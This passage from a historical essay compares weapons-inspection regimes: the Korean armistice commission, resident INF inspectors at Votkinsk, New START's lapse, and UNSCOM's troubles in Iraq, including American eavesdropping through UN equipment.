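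In December 1954, Sweden complained at the United Nations that the commission had an even number of members. If the two sides could have agreed on a fifth member, it might have broken the ties, and more mobile teams would then have gone north. But a fifth member would not have helped the teams much after they arrived. The team at Uiju won its vote, reached the airfield and still could not see the records.

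### Attacks on the teams in the South

South Korea had not signed the armistice, and its government feared that the North was rearming while inspectors restrained the South. It was a spoiler outside the agreement, but it could reach the inspection teams because they lived on its territory. The UN Command hosted the teams, and its American troops had to protect Polish and Czechoslovak officers from South Korea, a US ally.

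General Maxwell Taylor (1954), then commander of the US Eighth Army in Korea, reported three incidents to Washington. On 31 July 1954 about 200 demonstrators tried to cross the causeway to Wolmi Island, where the Inchon team lived, and American military police turned them back. That evening someone fired four shots into the inspectors' mess hall at Pusan. The next night someone threw three bombs made from beer cans into the compound at Kunsan, and one exploded. Nobody was hurt. Jonsson dates the shots to 1 August and the bombing to a few days later, but Taylor's cable is probably more reliable because he sent it that week and timed each incident to the minute.

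The demonstrations of 1955 were larger. On 5 August the South Korean government told the commission to leave by midnight on 13 August. Four days later war veterans tried to storm Wolmi Island, and American guards drove them off with fire hoses, tear gas and warning shots. The clashes injured seven Americans and ten Koreans, and another 300 veterans charged the next day, according to Papers Past's *CLASHES IN KOREA*. Korean police blamed the Koreans' injuries on American bayonets, while the US Army called them "self-inflicted", as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *DISTURBANCES IN KOREA* (1955).

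Newsreel notes held by Learning on Screen, a British film archive, give a total of 44 Americans and a hundred demonstrators injured. The lower figures cover a single day, so they are compatible with this total. Jonsson also repeats a claim that nine million people demonstrated between August and December. South Korea had only about 21 million people, so the organisers probably counted many demonstrators more than once or did not count them at all. President Syngman Rhee's government had organised the protests, and they stopped in early December after firm advice from Washington.

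None of these accounts mentions an injured inspector. The attacks mattered mainly because of the precautions that followed. From November 1954 the Americans confined the teams in the South and flew them to inspections by helicopter. Fritz Real, who led the Swiss delegation, described one such inspection in February 1956. The helicopter circled about 50 metres above a harbour with dark material covering its windows. An American officer opened the door a little so that the inspectors could glimpse the wharves, then closed it, and the inspection was over. The precautions were also dangerous. On 7 November 1955 an American helicopter crashed at Kunsan, killing three members of the Polish delegation.

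### The end of the inspections

Sweden and Switzerland had wanted to dissolve the commission since April 1954, when they raised the idea with Washington and Beijing. The Americans were willing, but the Chinese foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, refused, calling the commission "an island of contacts in a sea without contacts". In September 1955 the two sides settled for withdrawing four of the ten teams at the ports.

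On 31 May 1956 the senior American delegate at Panmunjom, General Robert Gard, announced that the UN Command would suspend inspections in the South as long as the North broke the rules. The armistice allowed amendments only by mutual agreement. According to the State Department, Washington defended the suspension in its report to the United Nations as a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had failed to honour. The North offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if the commission could still send mobile teams, and Gard refused. The offer was worth little, since two votes could still have kept any mobile team at Panmunjom.

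The suspension took effect on 9 June, and by 12 June every team was back at Panmunjom. The commission kept meeting each week, usually for two to four minutes.

Paragraph 13(d) itself remained in force for another year. On 21 June 1957 the UN Command announced that it would no longer consider itself bound by the paragraph until the military balance was restored and the North showed that it meant to comply. On 29 January 1958 newspapers reported that American nuclear weapons were in South Korea. Five days later, near Seoul, the army paraded Honest John rockets and heavy artillery, both of which could fire nuclear warheads. The North sent a letter of complaint to the commission, which argued about it for three meetings and then forwarded it with a note saying that the commission had "considered" it.

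### Northern cheating or a wish to rearm

One explanation is that inspection failed because the North cheated. The order of events supports this. Northern officials were blocking inspectors eight months before the UN Command imposed its own restrictions, so they were not retaliating. The Swedes and Swiss, who had no armies in Korea to re-equip, had also concluded by the spring of 1954 that the inspections were pointless.

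The size of the northern build-up is less certain. American intelligence counted more than 400 aircraft in early 1955, and a State Department cable of May 1957, published by the National Security Archive, an American research institute, refers to a 625-plane air force. Both figures came from the US government, which wanted to be rid of the limits, and the commission could neither confirm nor refute them. Because the commission failed to inspect the North, it also did not produce the evidence that would have justified ending inspection.

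Cheating only partly explains what the Americans did. Weilenmann thought the UN Command had never cared much about inspections, because it had agreed to three northern ports where it knew there would be nothing to inspect. As early as April 1954, its commander, General John Hull, had proposed dropping both the inspectors and 13(d). Walter Robertson (1957), a senior diplomat, wrote in *Introduction of Atomic Weapons into Korea* that the Defense Department had "long pressed" for modern weapons there.

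The strongest evidence comes from a dispute inside Washington. The State Department was willing to let the UN Command replace obsolete equipment with new models under a liberal reading of 13(d). Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would not agree unless the order included the Honest John and a 280-millimetre gun that could also fire nuclear shells. According to a U.S. State Department memorandum, the department's lawyers said the armistice could not justify either weapon. So the Americans could probably have matched the North's jets without renouncing 13(d), but they could not have brought in nuclear artillery. Even after the renunciation, Washington at first held back these weapons. Lemnitzer (1957), by then the UN commander, objected in *Telegram From the Commander in Chief, United Nations Command (Lemnitzer)* that he had hoped for "no restrictions whatsoever".

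Both sides wanted to rearm, but it was the Americans and South Koreans who removed the commission. The North, China and the Soviet Union wanted to keep it because it hardly hindered the North's imports and let their allies observe southern ports. The second explanation, that inspection was removed because both sides wanted to rearm, is therefore only partly right.

The South Korean historian Kim Bo-Young argues that the Americans suspended inspections in 1956 to prepare for nuclear weapons. That seems too simple, because they left the limit on weapons in paragraph 13(d) in force, and the State and Defense departments were still arguing about nuclear weapons the following spring. Northern obstruction is enough to explain why the inspections were worthless by the end of 1953, but the limit on weapons would not have ended without the American wish for nuclear artillery.

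## Inspectors stationed at rival missile factories

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to live near each other's missile factories, whereas the inspectors in Korea were supposed to be neutral. Americans stayed at one plant in the Ural Mountains for about two decades, and nobody drove them out.

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated 2,692, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, was hard to tell from the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty did not cover. The factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25. The two had similar first stages and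 travelled in similar canisters and railcars. According to an official American history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres.

Each side could therefore keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants around the clock for up to 13 years. The first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk, then a city closed to foreigners, on 2 July 1988. Soviet inspectors arrived the same day at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until 1987. The Soviet inspectors delayed their first shift until 5 July out of respect for Independence Day.

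### At the factory gate

The Americans had a compound of about a hectare, 50 yards from the main exit at Votkinsk. They patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter but could not go inside. Anything big enough to be a banned missile had to leave through a single gate, where the inspectors' rights depended on the item's size and what the Soviets declared it to be. The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the rules.

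| What left through the gate | What the inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| A vehicle too small or too light to hold a banned missile or its longest stage | Weigh and measure the vehicle, then let it go |
| A larger vehicle that the host said held no missile | Look inside; the host had to show that any large container was not a banned missile |
| A vehicle that the host said held a missile | Weigh and measure the canister and X-ray its contents; open a canister eight times a year |

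Even when inspectors opened a canister, the missile stayed inside. They could choose which canisters to open, so the Soviets could not know in advance which shipments they could safely use to cheat. But eight openings a year gave limited protection. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented figure) and one was a disguised SS-20. Eight random openings would have a 10% chance of finding it. If ten were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be 67%. The X-ray machine mattered because it could check every canister.

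Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived at Votkinsk in 1991, recalled in a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists that everyone on the American team, including her, took 12-hour shifts watching the traffic. They had to ask a day ahead to leave the compound, and the Soviets refused about half the time. When they did leave, escorts went with them. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services.

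At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Soviet inspectors used a tape and a measuring rod to check whether large cargo exceeded the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They could also have installed an X-ray system but chose not to.

The treaty also gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at the other's declared missile bases and support sites, including closed ones. The quota was 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 in all. A team named the site only after landing in the country, and the host had to get the team there within nine hours. Twenty-five years earlier, the test-ban talks had stalled over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. The new quota was easier to accept because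 inspectors could go only to places on an agreed list, which also meant they could not uncover a secret missile base.

### Three missiles leave without an X-ray

The X-ray machine, CargoScan, caused the most serious dispute. Soviet negotiators had proposed imaging devices, but the machine took until January 1990 to install. The Americans declared it ready in February, but the Soviets disagreed and raised objections about the storage of its data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lifflander (2015), a former inspector there, recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets also worried that X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and that the images might reveal design details. American sources told the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) that Moscow wanted the machine to photograph only as much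 of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. The Americans measured it, but the Soviets refused their request to scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building inside the American compound, where it stayed for eight days. Two American newspaper columnists claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors. According to Lifflander, the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone and put them on the floor while the two sides threw a foam football around. His account is probably nearer the truth, since he was there and the official history mentions no such threat.

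The factory's managers were also impatient because the Soviet Defence Ministry fined the factory for late deliveries. They asked the Americans, half-jokingly, to help pay the $27,000 it already owed. On 9 March the Soviets announced that the missile was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, protested and used his right to have the canister opened. The inspectors looked inside by flashlight and saw three stages, which suggested it was an SS-25. The railcar then left unscanned, and two more followed that day after only manual checks.

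Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. It had just emerged that East Germany held 24 Soviet-made missiles of another banned type, and the Bush administration worried that conservatives would use the two episodes against the larger arms treaties it was negotiating. Experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk reviewing the procedures. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scan. By the end of March the machine was scanning missiles. Washington classed the incident as an "ambiguity" in the treaty rather than a violation.

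The Soviet fear was reasonable, since CargoScan was the only device at the gate that could image the inside of every missile. But the same fear would also have been a good excuse for hiding an SS-20. The right to open a canister helped inspectors distinguish a real concern from an excuse, at least for the first missile. In Korea, inspectors who could not see an airfield's flight records had no alternative.

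### What protected the inspectors

Each side had inspectors at the other's factory, so each could respond to mistreatment of its own inspectors by mistreating the other side's. Officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to see for themselves. The United States built the Soviets a $1.6 million housing complex with a swimming pool and tennis court, although the treaty made the Soviets pay for it. The Soviet inspectors moved in about two weeks after the Americans got their own permanent quarters.

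Reciprocity probably did much to keep daily life civil, but the exchange was unequal, because inspectors could learn less at Magna, a former rocket-motor plant, than at Votkinsk, a working missile factory. The exchange ended on 31 May 2001, when INF monitoring stopped at both plants. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range missiles, but Russia's right to monitor a plant in Utah had lapsed because the United States had stopped making the missile in question. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* shows that the Americans were still at Votkinsk in March 2007, though START did not allow them to X-ray missiles. Russia did not insist on monitoring an American factory in return, perhaps because it could still inspect other American sites. START expired in December 2009, and its successor provided for no resident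 inspectors. Russia only had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left Votkinsk.

Reciprocity can also spread obstruction, as it did in Korea when the UN Command copied the North's restrictions.

Diplomatic immunity explains less, because it did not oblige the host to keep the inspectors. The treaty protected them from arrest and made their homes and papers inviolable, so the host could not hold one hostage or try one for spying. But the host could reject a proposed resident inspector, and if it decided that one had broken the rules, the other side had to withdraw that person immediately. This may have helped the inspections survive, because a host that suspected an inspector of spying could send that person home without closing the mission.

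The narrow procedures mattered more. An inspector at the gate had no reason to see a small crate, a workshop or a design office. During short-notice inspections, only the host's escorts could operate the cameras, and each side got a copy of every photograph. Both sides signed the measurements. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these rules raised the chance of detecting an SS-20 while giving away little else. The CargoScan dispute supports this explanation, since it arose at the one point where the procedures didn't make clear how much the Americans would see.

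A Special Verification Commission in Geneva handled disagreements. It met 26 times in 13 years and agreed on 16 amendments to the inspection procedures, according to the U.S. State Department. Like the commission in Korea, it could act only with both sides' consent. It worked better because its members could change the rules before the two sides took fixed positions in a dispute, and were not trying to agree on who was guilty. But it did not prevent the standoff in 1990, which took a letter between foreign ministers and a visit by experts to resolve.

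Satellites gave both governments a second source of evidence, and the treaty forbade either side to interfere with them or hide missiles from them. In the early years, either side could also ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs at a mobile-missile base within six hours. If a host had blocked inspectors, its rival could still have watched by satellite. This helps explain why both sides had confidence in the treaty as a whole, but not why the host tolerated inspectors at Votkinsk, where they were needed because a satellite could not see into a canister.

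Finally, each host controlled its own territory, which best explains the absence of violence. In Korea, American troops had to defend inspectors from crowds that an allied government had organised. No crowd could have gathered outside a secret Soviet factory without official approval, and Washington would have held Moscow responsible if one had. American opponents of the treaty, such as Senator Jesse Helms, attacked it in Washington, where they cited the delays to CargoScan as proof that nobody could verify peace. Control of territory does little to explain why the hosts kept letting inspectors in, since a government that can protect inspectors can also shut them out.

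### How the New START inspections ended

START's successor, New START, took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, and kept most of these protections. Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, and at ten of them it could pick one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design as long as inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A commission dealt with disputes, and each side could also use satellites to check on the other.

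At first, Russia and the United States inspected each other at nearly the same pace. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters in 2012 that when Russia declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one a day or so later, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By February 2018 the two countries had made 252 inspections together, according to the Arms Control Association. That is exactly 36 a year for seven years, so neither side had left any of its allowed inspections unused, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. At the same rate, they would have reached about 325 before inspections stopped in 2020.

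Inspections under New START stopped by agreement because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but in August, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia closed its sites to inspection. According to TASS's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Russia's official reasons were that Western sanctions had barred the aircraft that would carry its inspectors, complicated their transit visas and made it hard to pay for services, which gave the Americans a "unilateral advantage".

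Russia's complaint that its inspectors could not reach the United States was fair if true, but travel problems were probably not what kept the inspectors out. The natural place to settle travel arrangements was the meeting of the treaty's commission, due in Egypt in November. Russia called the meeting off, at first describing it as postponed, and then refused to set a new date because of American policy on Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association.

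The pandemic made the refusal easier. No inspectors had come for more than two years, so Russia only had to decline to resume inspections, rather than expel anyone or turn a team back at an airport.

Washington first accused Russia of violating the treaty on 31 January 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. He promised to respect the limits but stopped supplying data. Reciprocity had kept the two sides' inspections level for years, but it now helped to dismantle what remained, as the United States responded in kind. From 1 June it withheld notices about the status and location of its missiles, as *US Will No Longer Alert Russia to Any Missile Changes* reported, and it also denied Russia inspections.

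The loss of inspections left the United States less certain about Russia's arsenal. The U.S. State Department (2025) said it could no longer give totals for Russia's strategic weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, successive American reports found no large-scale breach of the limits, but one said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. Satellites can count missile silos, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The former American diplomat Steven Pifer, quoted by Kelemen (2023), had warned that doubts about deterring cheating would grow as the gap in inspections lengthened.

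New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its limits for another year, but Washington never formally answered. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. The Trump administration wants a broader agreement that also covers Chinese weapons, but China has refused to join disarmament talks at this stage. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described Russia and the United States as having lived without arms control for half a year.

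Nothing has replaced the inspections. Each country relies on its own satellites and other intelligence, and the treaty's ban on interfering with them has also ended. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* points out that the American government's duty to certify each year that its satellites were good enough to monitor Russia lapsed with the treaty.

### Inspectors who answer to a rival

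The INF protocol required inspectors to be citizens of the country that sent them. They were openly partisan, which avoided several problems that had crippled the neutral commission in Korea. They didn't have to persuade the other side to sign joint findings, as the Swedes had to persuade the Poles in Korea. Colonel George Connell, one of the first commanders at Votkinsk, said he was "paid to be skeptical", and the Soviets gained nothing by accusing him of bias because nobody had claimed he was impartial. His own government believed his reports. It could also retaliate if the Soviets obstructed him, whereas Sweden and Switzerland hosted no inspectors from the northern side whom they could expel.

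Stationing inspectors at a rival's missile factory increased the risk of espionage. A host that admits a rival's officers must assume they will report everything they see to their government, so it will insist on narrow rules. The rules at Votkinsk were narrow enough for the Soviets to accept and still gave the Americans the information they needed, because the inspectors only had to check the size of a missile. An inspection that required broader access would have been harder to entrust to a rival.

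Rival inspectors can also do little to convince anyone else. INF inspectors could not disclose their findings without their own government's permission, and no outside body ruled on disputes. This became a problem after INF inspections ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia said the missile's range was too short for the treaty to cover. In December 2018 it refused to let Americans inspect the missile, The Moscow Times reported in *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). Other governments had to decide whose word to take, and the United States withdrew from the treaty the following year.

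Inspections between rivals are also vulnerable to their other disputes. In 2022 Russia could punish the United States over Ukraine by keeping American inspectors out. Keeping out a neutral body's inspectors would have hurt the United States less directly and might have offended more countries. But neutral inspectors would still have needed Russia's permission to enter its missile bases.

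## Weapons inspectors in Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Russia could close its missile bases to Americans in 2022 because New START's inspections depended on Russian consent. In Iraq, the UN Security Council tried to carry out inspections without relying on the host's consent. In April 1991, just after an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, and gave the nuclear part of the job to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An embargo on Iraqi oil was to last until Iraq complied.

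### Inspectors who could go anywhere

UNSCOM had far broader powers than the inspectors in Korea or at Votkinsk. It could inspect sites of its own choosing as well as those Iraq declared, according to the UN Security Council's summary of *Security Council resolution 687 (1991)*. Its teams arrived at short notice, searched offices for documents, and tagged machinery with both civilian and military uses so that later teams could tell whether anyone had moved it. They installed air samplers at chemical plants to detect traces of banned agents. From May 1993 they also set up video cameras, which eventually covered more than 300 factories and laboratories, as Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post*.

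Many Security Council members expected the inspections to take no more than a year, but they lasted more than seven. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced UNSCOM, attributes the delay partly to a vague mandate. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time, but they also had to respect Iraq's sovereignty, which gave Iraqi officials grounds for keeping them out of sensitive sites.

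### Hidden weapons and closed gates

In September 1991 a team led by the American David Kay searched two buildings in Baghdad and found documents about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi guards took back the papers from one building. When the inspectors refused to hand over those from the other, the guards kept all 44 inspectors in the car park for four days. The inspectors slept in their vehicles and gave interviews by satellite telephone until Iraq, under pressure from the UN Security Council, let them leave with the documents.

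Iraq accused Kay of working for the CIA. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, later told Gellman that American team leaders had reported directly to Washington during one of the first controversial inspections in 1991. He said he had reacted strongly and stopped the practice.

Iraq also lied about its arsenal. Its 1991 declaration left out about two thirds of its working missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all its biological weapons. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, along with many of the records, so it could not prove its later claim that it had destroyed everything.

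Iraq's account of its work on the nerve agent VX, for example, kept changing. In 1991 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of much more, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005).

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan in August 1995 and described how the government hid things from inspectors. He also told his debriefers, who according to Democracy Now! included Ekéus, that Iraq had destroyed the weapons. After his defection, Iraq admitted to a policy of concealment. The inspectors concluded that they needed to search harder. This was reasonable after four years of lies, although Kamel was probably right about the weapons.

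By 1997 the main dispute was over Iraq's refusal to let inspectors enter Saddam's palaces and other presidential sites. Iraq also barred American inspectors for a time. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and agreed on special procedures for eight presidential sites, under which diplomats would accompany the inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* records that the Security Council endorsed the deal and threatened Iraq with the "severest consequences" for breaking it. The procedures were a form of managed access, though they protected a ruler's safety and dignity rather than trade or military secrets.

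Iraq broke the agreement on 5 August 1998 by banning inspections, though it left the cameras and other monitoring in place. On 31 October it banned monitoring too, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. It backed down in November, when American bombers were already in the air. A month later Ekéus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams.

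### Listening to Saddam's bodyguards

By then, UNSCOM had been eavesdropping on Iraq for more than two years. Kamel had said that Iraq's Special Republican Guard and Special Security Organization moved the hidden material around. The same two forces guarded Saddam, so anyone who listened to their radios for news of weapons would also learn about his security.

Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer on UNSCOM's staff, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners, and Ekéus approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks and recorded warnings that a team was coming and orders to hide things. Other governments had to decode and translate the tapes, so the information arrived too late to use during that inspection. British analysts, who did much of this work, grew tired of listening to thousands of hours of conversation that was 99% useless,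 according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999).

The inspectors did not always see the results. In a September 1996 memo to the director of the CIA, Ekéus complained that UNSCOM had carried out three of these missions that year and could not get the data (Gellman, 1999).

In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping. It replaced the backpacks with hidden automatic devices that sent signals by satellite to the National Security Agency in Maryland. Only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, received the transcripts, and some of those were incomplete.

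Ritter resigned that August and said Washington had "bullied their way in", pushing out the British and Israelis and sharing nothing with UNSCOM. American officials told the *Washington Post* that the devices kept inspectors safe and that Butler and Duelfer got everything relevant to their work, though not Ritter, who was under investigation for allegedly passing secrets to Israel. Klevnas reproduced the *Post* article in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. UNSCOM could not check what the Americans held back, so neither account settles how much they shared.

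### Antennas in the camera relays

The other operation was worse for UNSCOM because its leaders had not agreed to it. At first, inspectors drove out to collect tapes from UNSCOM's cameras. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman, whose sources were American officials and classified documents, the technicians who built the stations were American intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept the microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Aircraft and satellites have difficulty picking up such narrow beams.

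The intercepts revealed little about banned weapons. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops, but American war planners valued the information. The CIA told Duelfer about the operation so that UNSCOM staff would not interfere, but it did not tell Ekéus or Butler. American officials said they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control but thought the operation was unlikely to be discovered.

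Some of UNSCOM's technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when American U-2 spy planes passed overhead. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed coded transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's offices. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked the Americans for an explanation in May 1997, but they did not give one.

### Who denied what

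The *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* first reported the radio intercepts on 6 January 1999. Annan's advisers told the *Post* that he had convincing evidence of American misuse of UNSCOM. Annan's spokesman replied the same day that Annan had "only rumours" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999). Butler told reporters, "We have never conducted spying for anybody" (Lippman and Goshko, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, 1999). Within two days American officials had confirmed the intercepts but said that anything they learned about Saddam's security was a by-product. One White House aide told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

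The aide was partly right. The Council had sent UNSCOM to find what Iraq wanted to hide, and if Saddam's bodyguards were also hiding weapons, UNSCOM could hardly avoid hearing them. But that argument does not apply to the antennas, which picked up ordinary soldiers' communications. When the *Post* reported on the antennas in March, American spokesmen neither confirmed nor denied the story. Ekéus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed extra parts. Butler told associates that if it was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers".

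The radio intercepts are therefore well established, while the account of the antennas relies on anonymous sources and unpublished documents. The sources gave detailed accounts, however, and American spokesmen who had earlier denied planting agents in UNSCOM declined to repeat those denials.

How much the Americans gained is also uncertain. Officials told TIME that the radio devices could have supplied details about possible bombing targets but had helped only moderately. The December 1998 bombing hit the headquarters of the Special Security Organization and the home of the man who ran both Saddam's protection and the concealment of weapons. Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, found no proof that the intercepts had guided those strikes. But an Iraqi officer who had let inspectors in and later saw those buildings in ruins would have believed that they had, even without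 proof.

### The bombing and the divided Council

Butler withdrew his inspectors from Baghdad just before the United States and Britain, both members of the Security Council, began bombing Iraq on 16 December. Iraq had banned the inspectors' work twice that year, but they left because of the coming attack. After four days of strikes, Iraq refused to let them return. Newspapers often wrote afterwards that Iraq had expelled them, a mistake that FAIR, an American media watchdog, documented across multiple articles.

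The Council was already split over sanctions before the spying reports appeared. The United States and Britain wanted to keep them until Iraq had accounted for all its weapons, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift them and rely on monitoring. The reports helped Iraq's defenders argue that the inspectorate itself was the problem. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and on 4 February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Some American politicians suspected that people around Annan had leaked the spying story to get rid of Butler.

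Iraq kept using the affair for years. In July 2002, Ekéus told Swedish radio that the United States had placed two people in UNSCOM as experts and sought information on Saddam's whereabouts. That September, Iraq's ambassador circulated a letter at the UN in which the foreign minister presented the interview as evidence of espionage (Aldouri, 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*). The minister left out Ekéus's view that the Americans had failed in practice and his accusation that Britain, France and Russia had also pressured inspectors. Iran's government has since made similar accusations against nuclear inspectors.

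Like the host state in Coe and Vaynman's model, Saddam already had reason to fear that a rival would use inspectors' findings to attack him. The Americans gave him another reason, but he also helped create the problem by assigning the same men to protect him and to hide his weapons.

### A new commission with its own staff

In March 1999 a panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim advised the Council that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone but that important gaps remained, especially over biological weapons. It recommended monitoring at least as intrusive as before, with inspectors who worked for the UN instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own work.

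In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Russia, France and China abstained. Annan nominated Ekéus to lead UNMOVIC, but the Council could not agree on him and chose Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | On loan from governments, which paid them | UN employees on fixed contracts |
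| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets; from 1996, 0.8% of Iraqi oil revenue | A share of Iraqi oil revenue from the start |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly its own |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for every inspector |
| Analysis | By the same experts who inspected | By a separate division |

Blix also changed the rules so that governments could give UNMOVIC tips about where to look but would get no intelligence in return. Ekéus had made inspectors sign a promise not to pass findings to their governments, but those governments still paid their salaries.

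The changes addressed the weakness that had been exploited through the antennas. UNSCOM still depended on donations and borrowed equipment when American technicians installed the relay stations. A spy could still have taken a job at UNMOVIC, but would have found it harder to bring in large amounts of unexamined electronics.

UNMOVIC's independence from governments left it with less expertise. Few people have ever made biological weapons or nerve gas in bulk, and most of them work for a handful of governments, which had lent UNSCOM some of their best experts in its early years. UNMOVIC kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the new arrangements were better at supervising the chairman than at controlling Iraq.

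### Sixteen weeks of searching

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. It relented in autumn 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade, and inspections began on 27 November. By 17 March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, between six and seven a day, and the IAEA 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

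Inspectors had much better access than in the 1990s. UNMOVIC (2003) reported in late February that it had announced none of its visits, that Iraqis had nearly always let its teams in promptly, and that it had no convincing evidence that Iraqis knew of visits in advance. Inspectors visited presidential sites and private houses, and took more than 300 chemical and biological samples.

The inspectors found a few empty chemical warheads that Iraq had not declared. They also determined that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly farther than 150 kilometres, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under their supervision. They checked intelligence reports of mobile germ-weapons laboratories but found no such laboratories.

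The inspectors made little progress with the old weapons, though. Iraqi workers dug up the remains of many bombs that Iraq said it had filled with biological agents and later destroyed. The fragments showed that Iraq had destroyed those bombs, but not how much agent it had made. Blix told the Council that nobody should assume a weapon still existed merely because Iraq could not account for it, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003).

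On 7 March Blix estimated that the remaining work would take months. Annan withdrew all UN staff on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began the next day. Blix (2003) noted in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that the inspectors left in good order and with full Iraqi cooperation. As in 1998, they left because members of the Council that had sent them were about to attack Iraq.

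### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The United States then sent its own investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, who could question captured officials and read government files. Kay, the inspector from the car park, led the group at first. He told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. Duelfer took over and published the group's main report that autumn.

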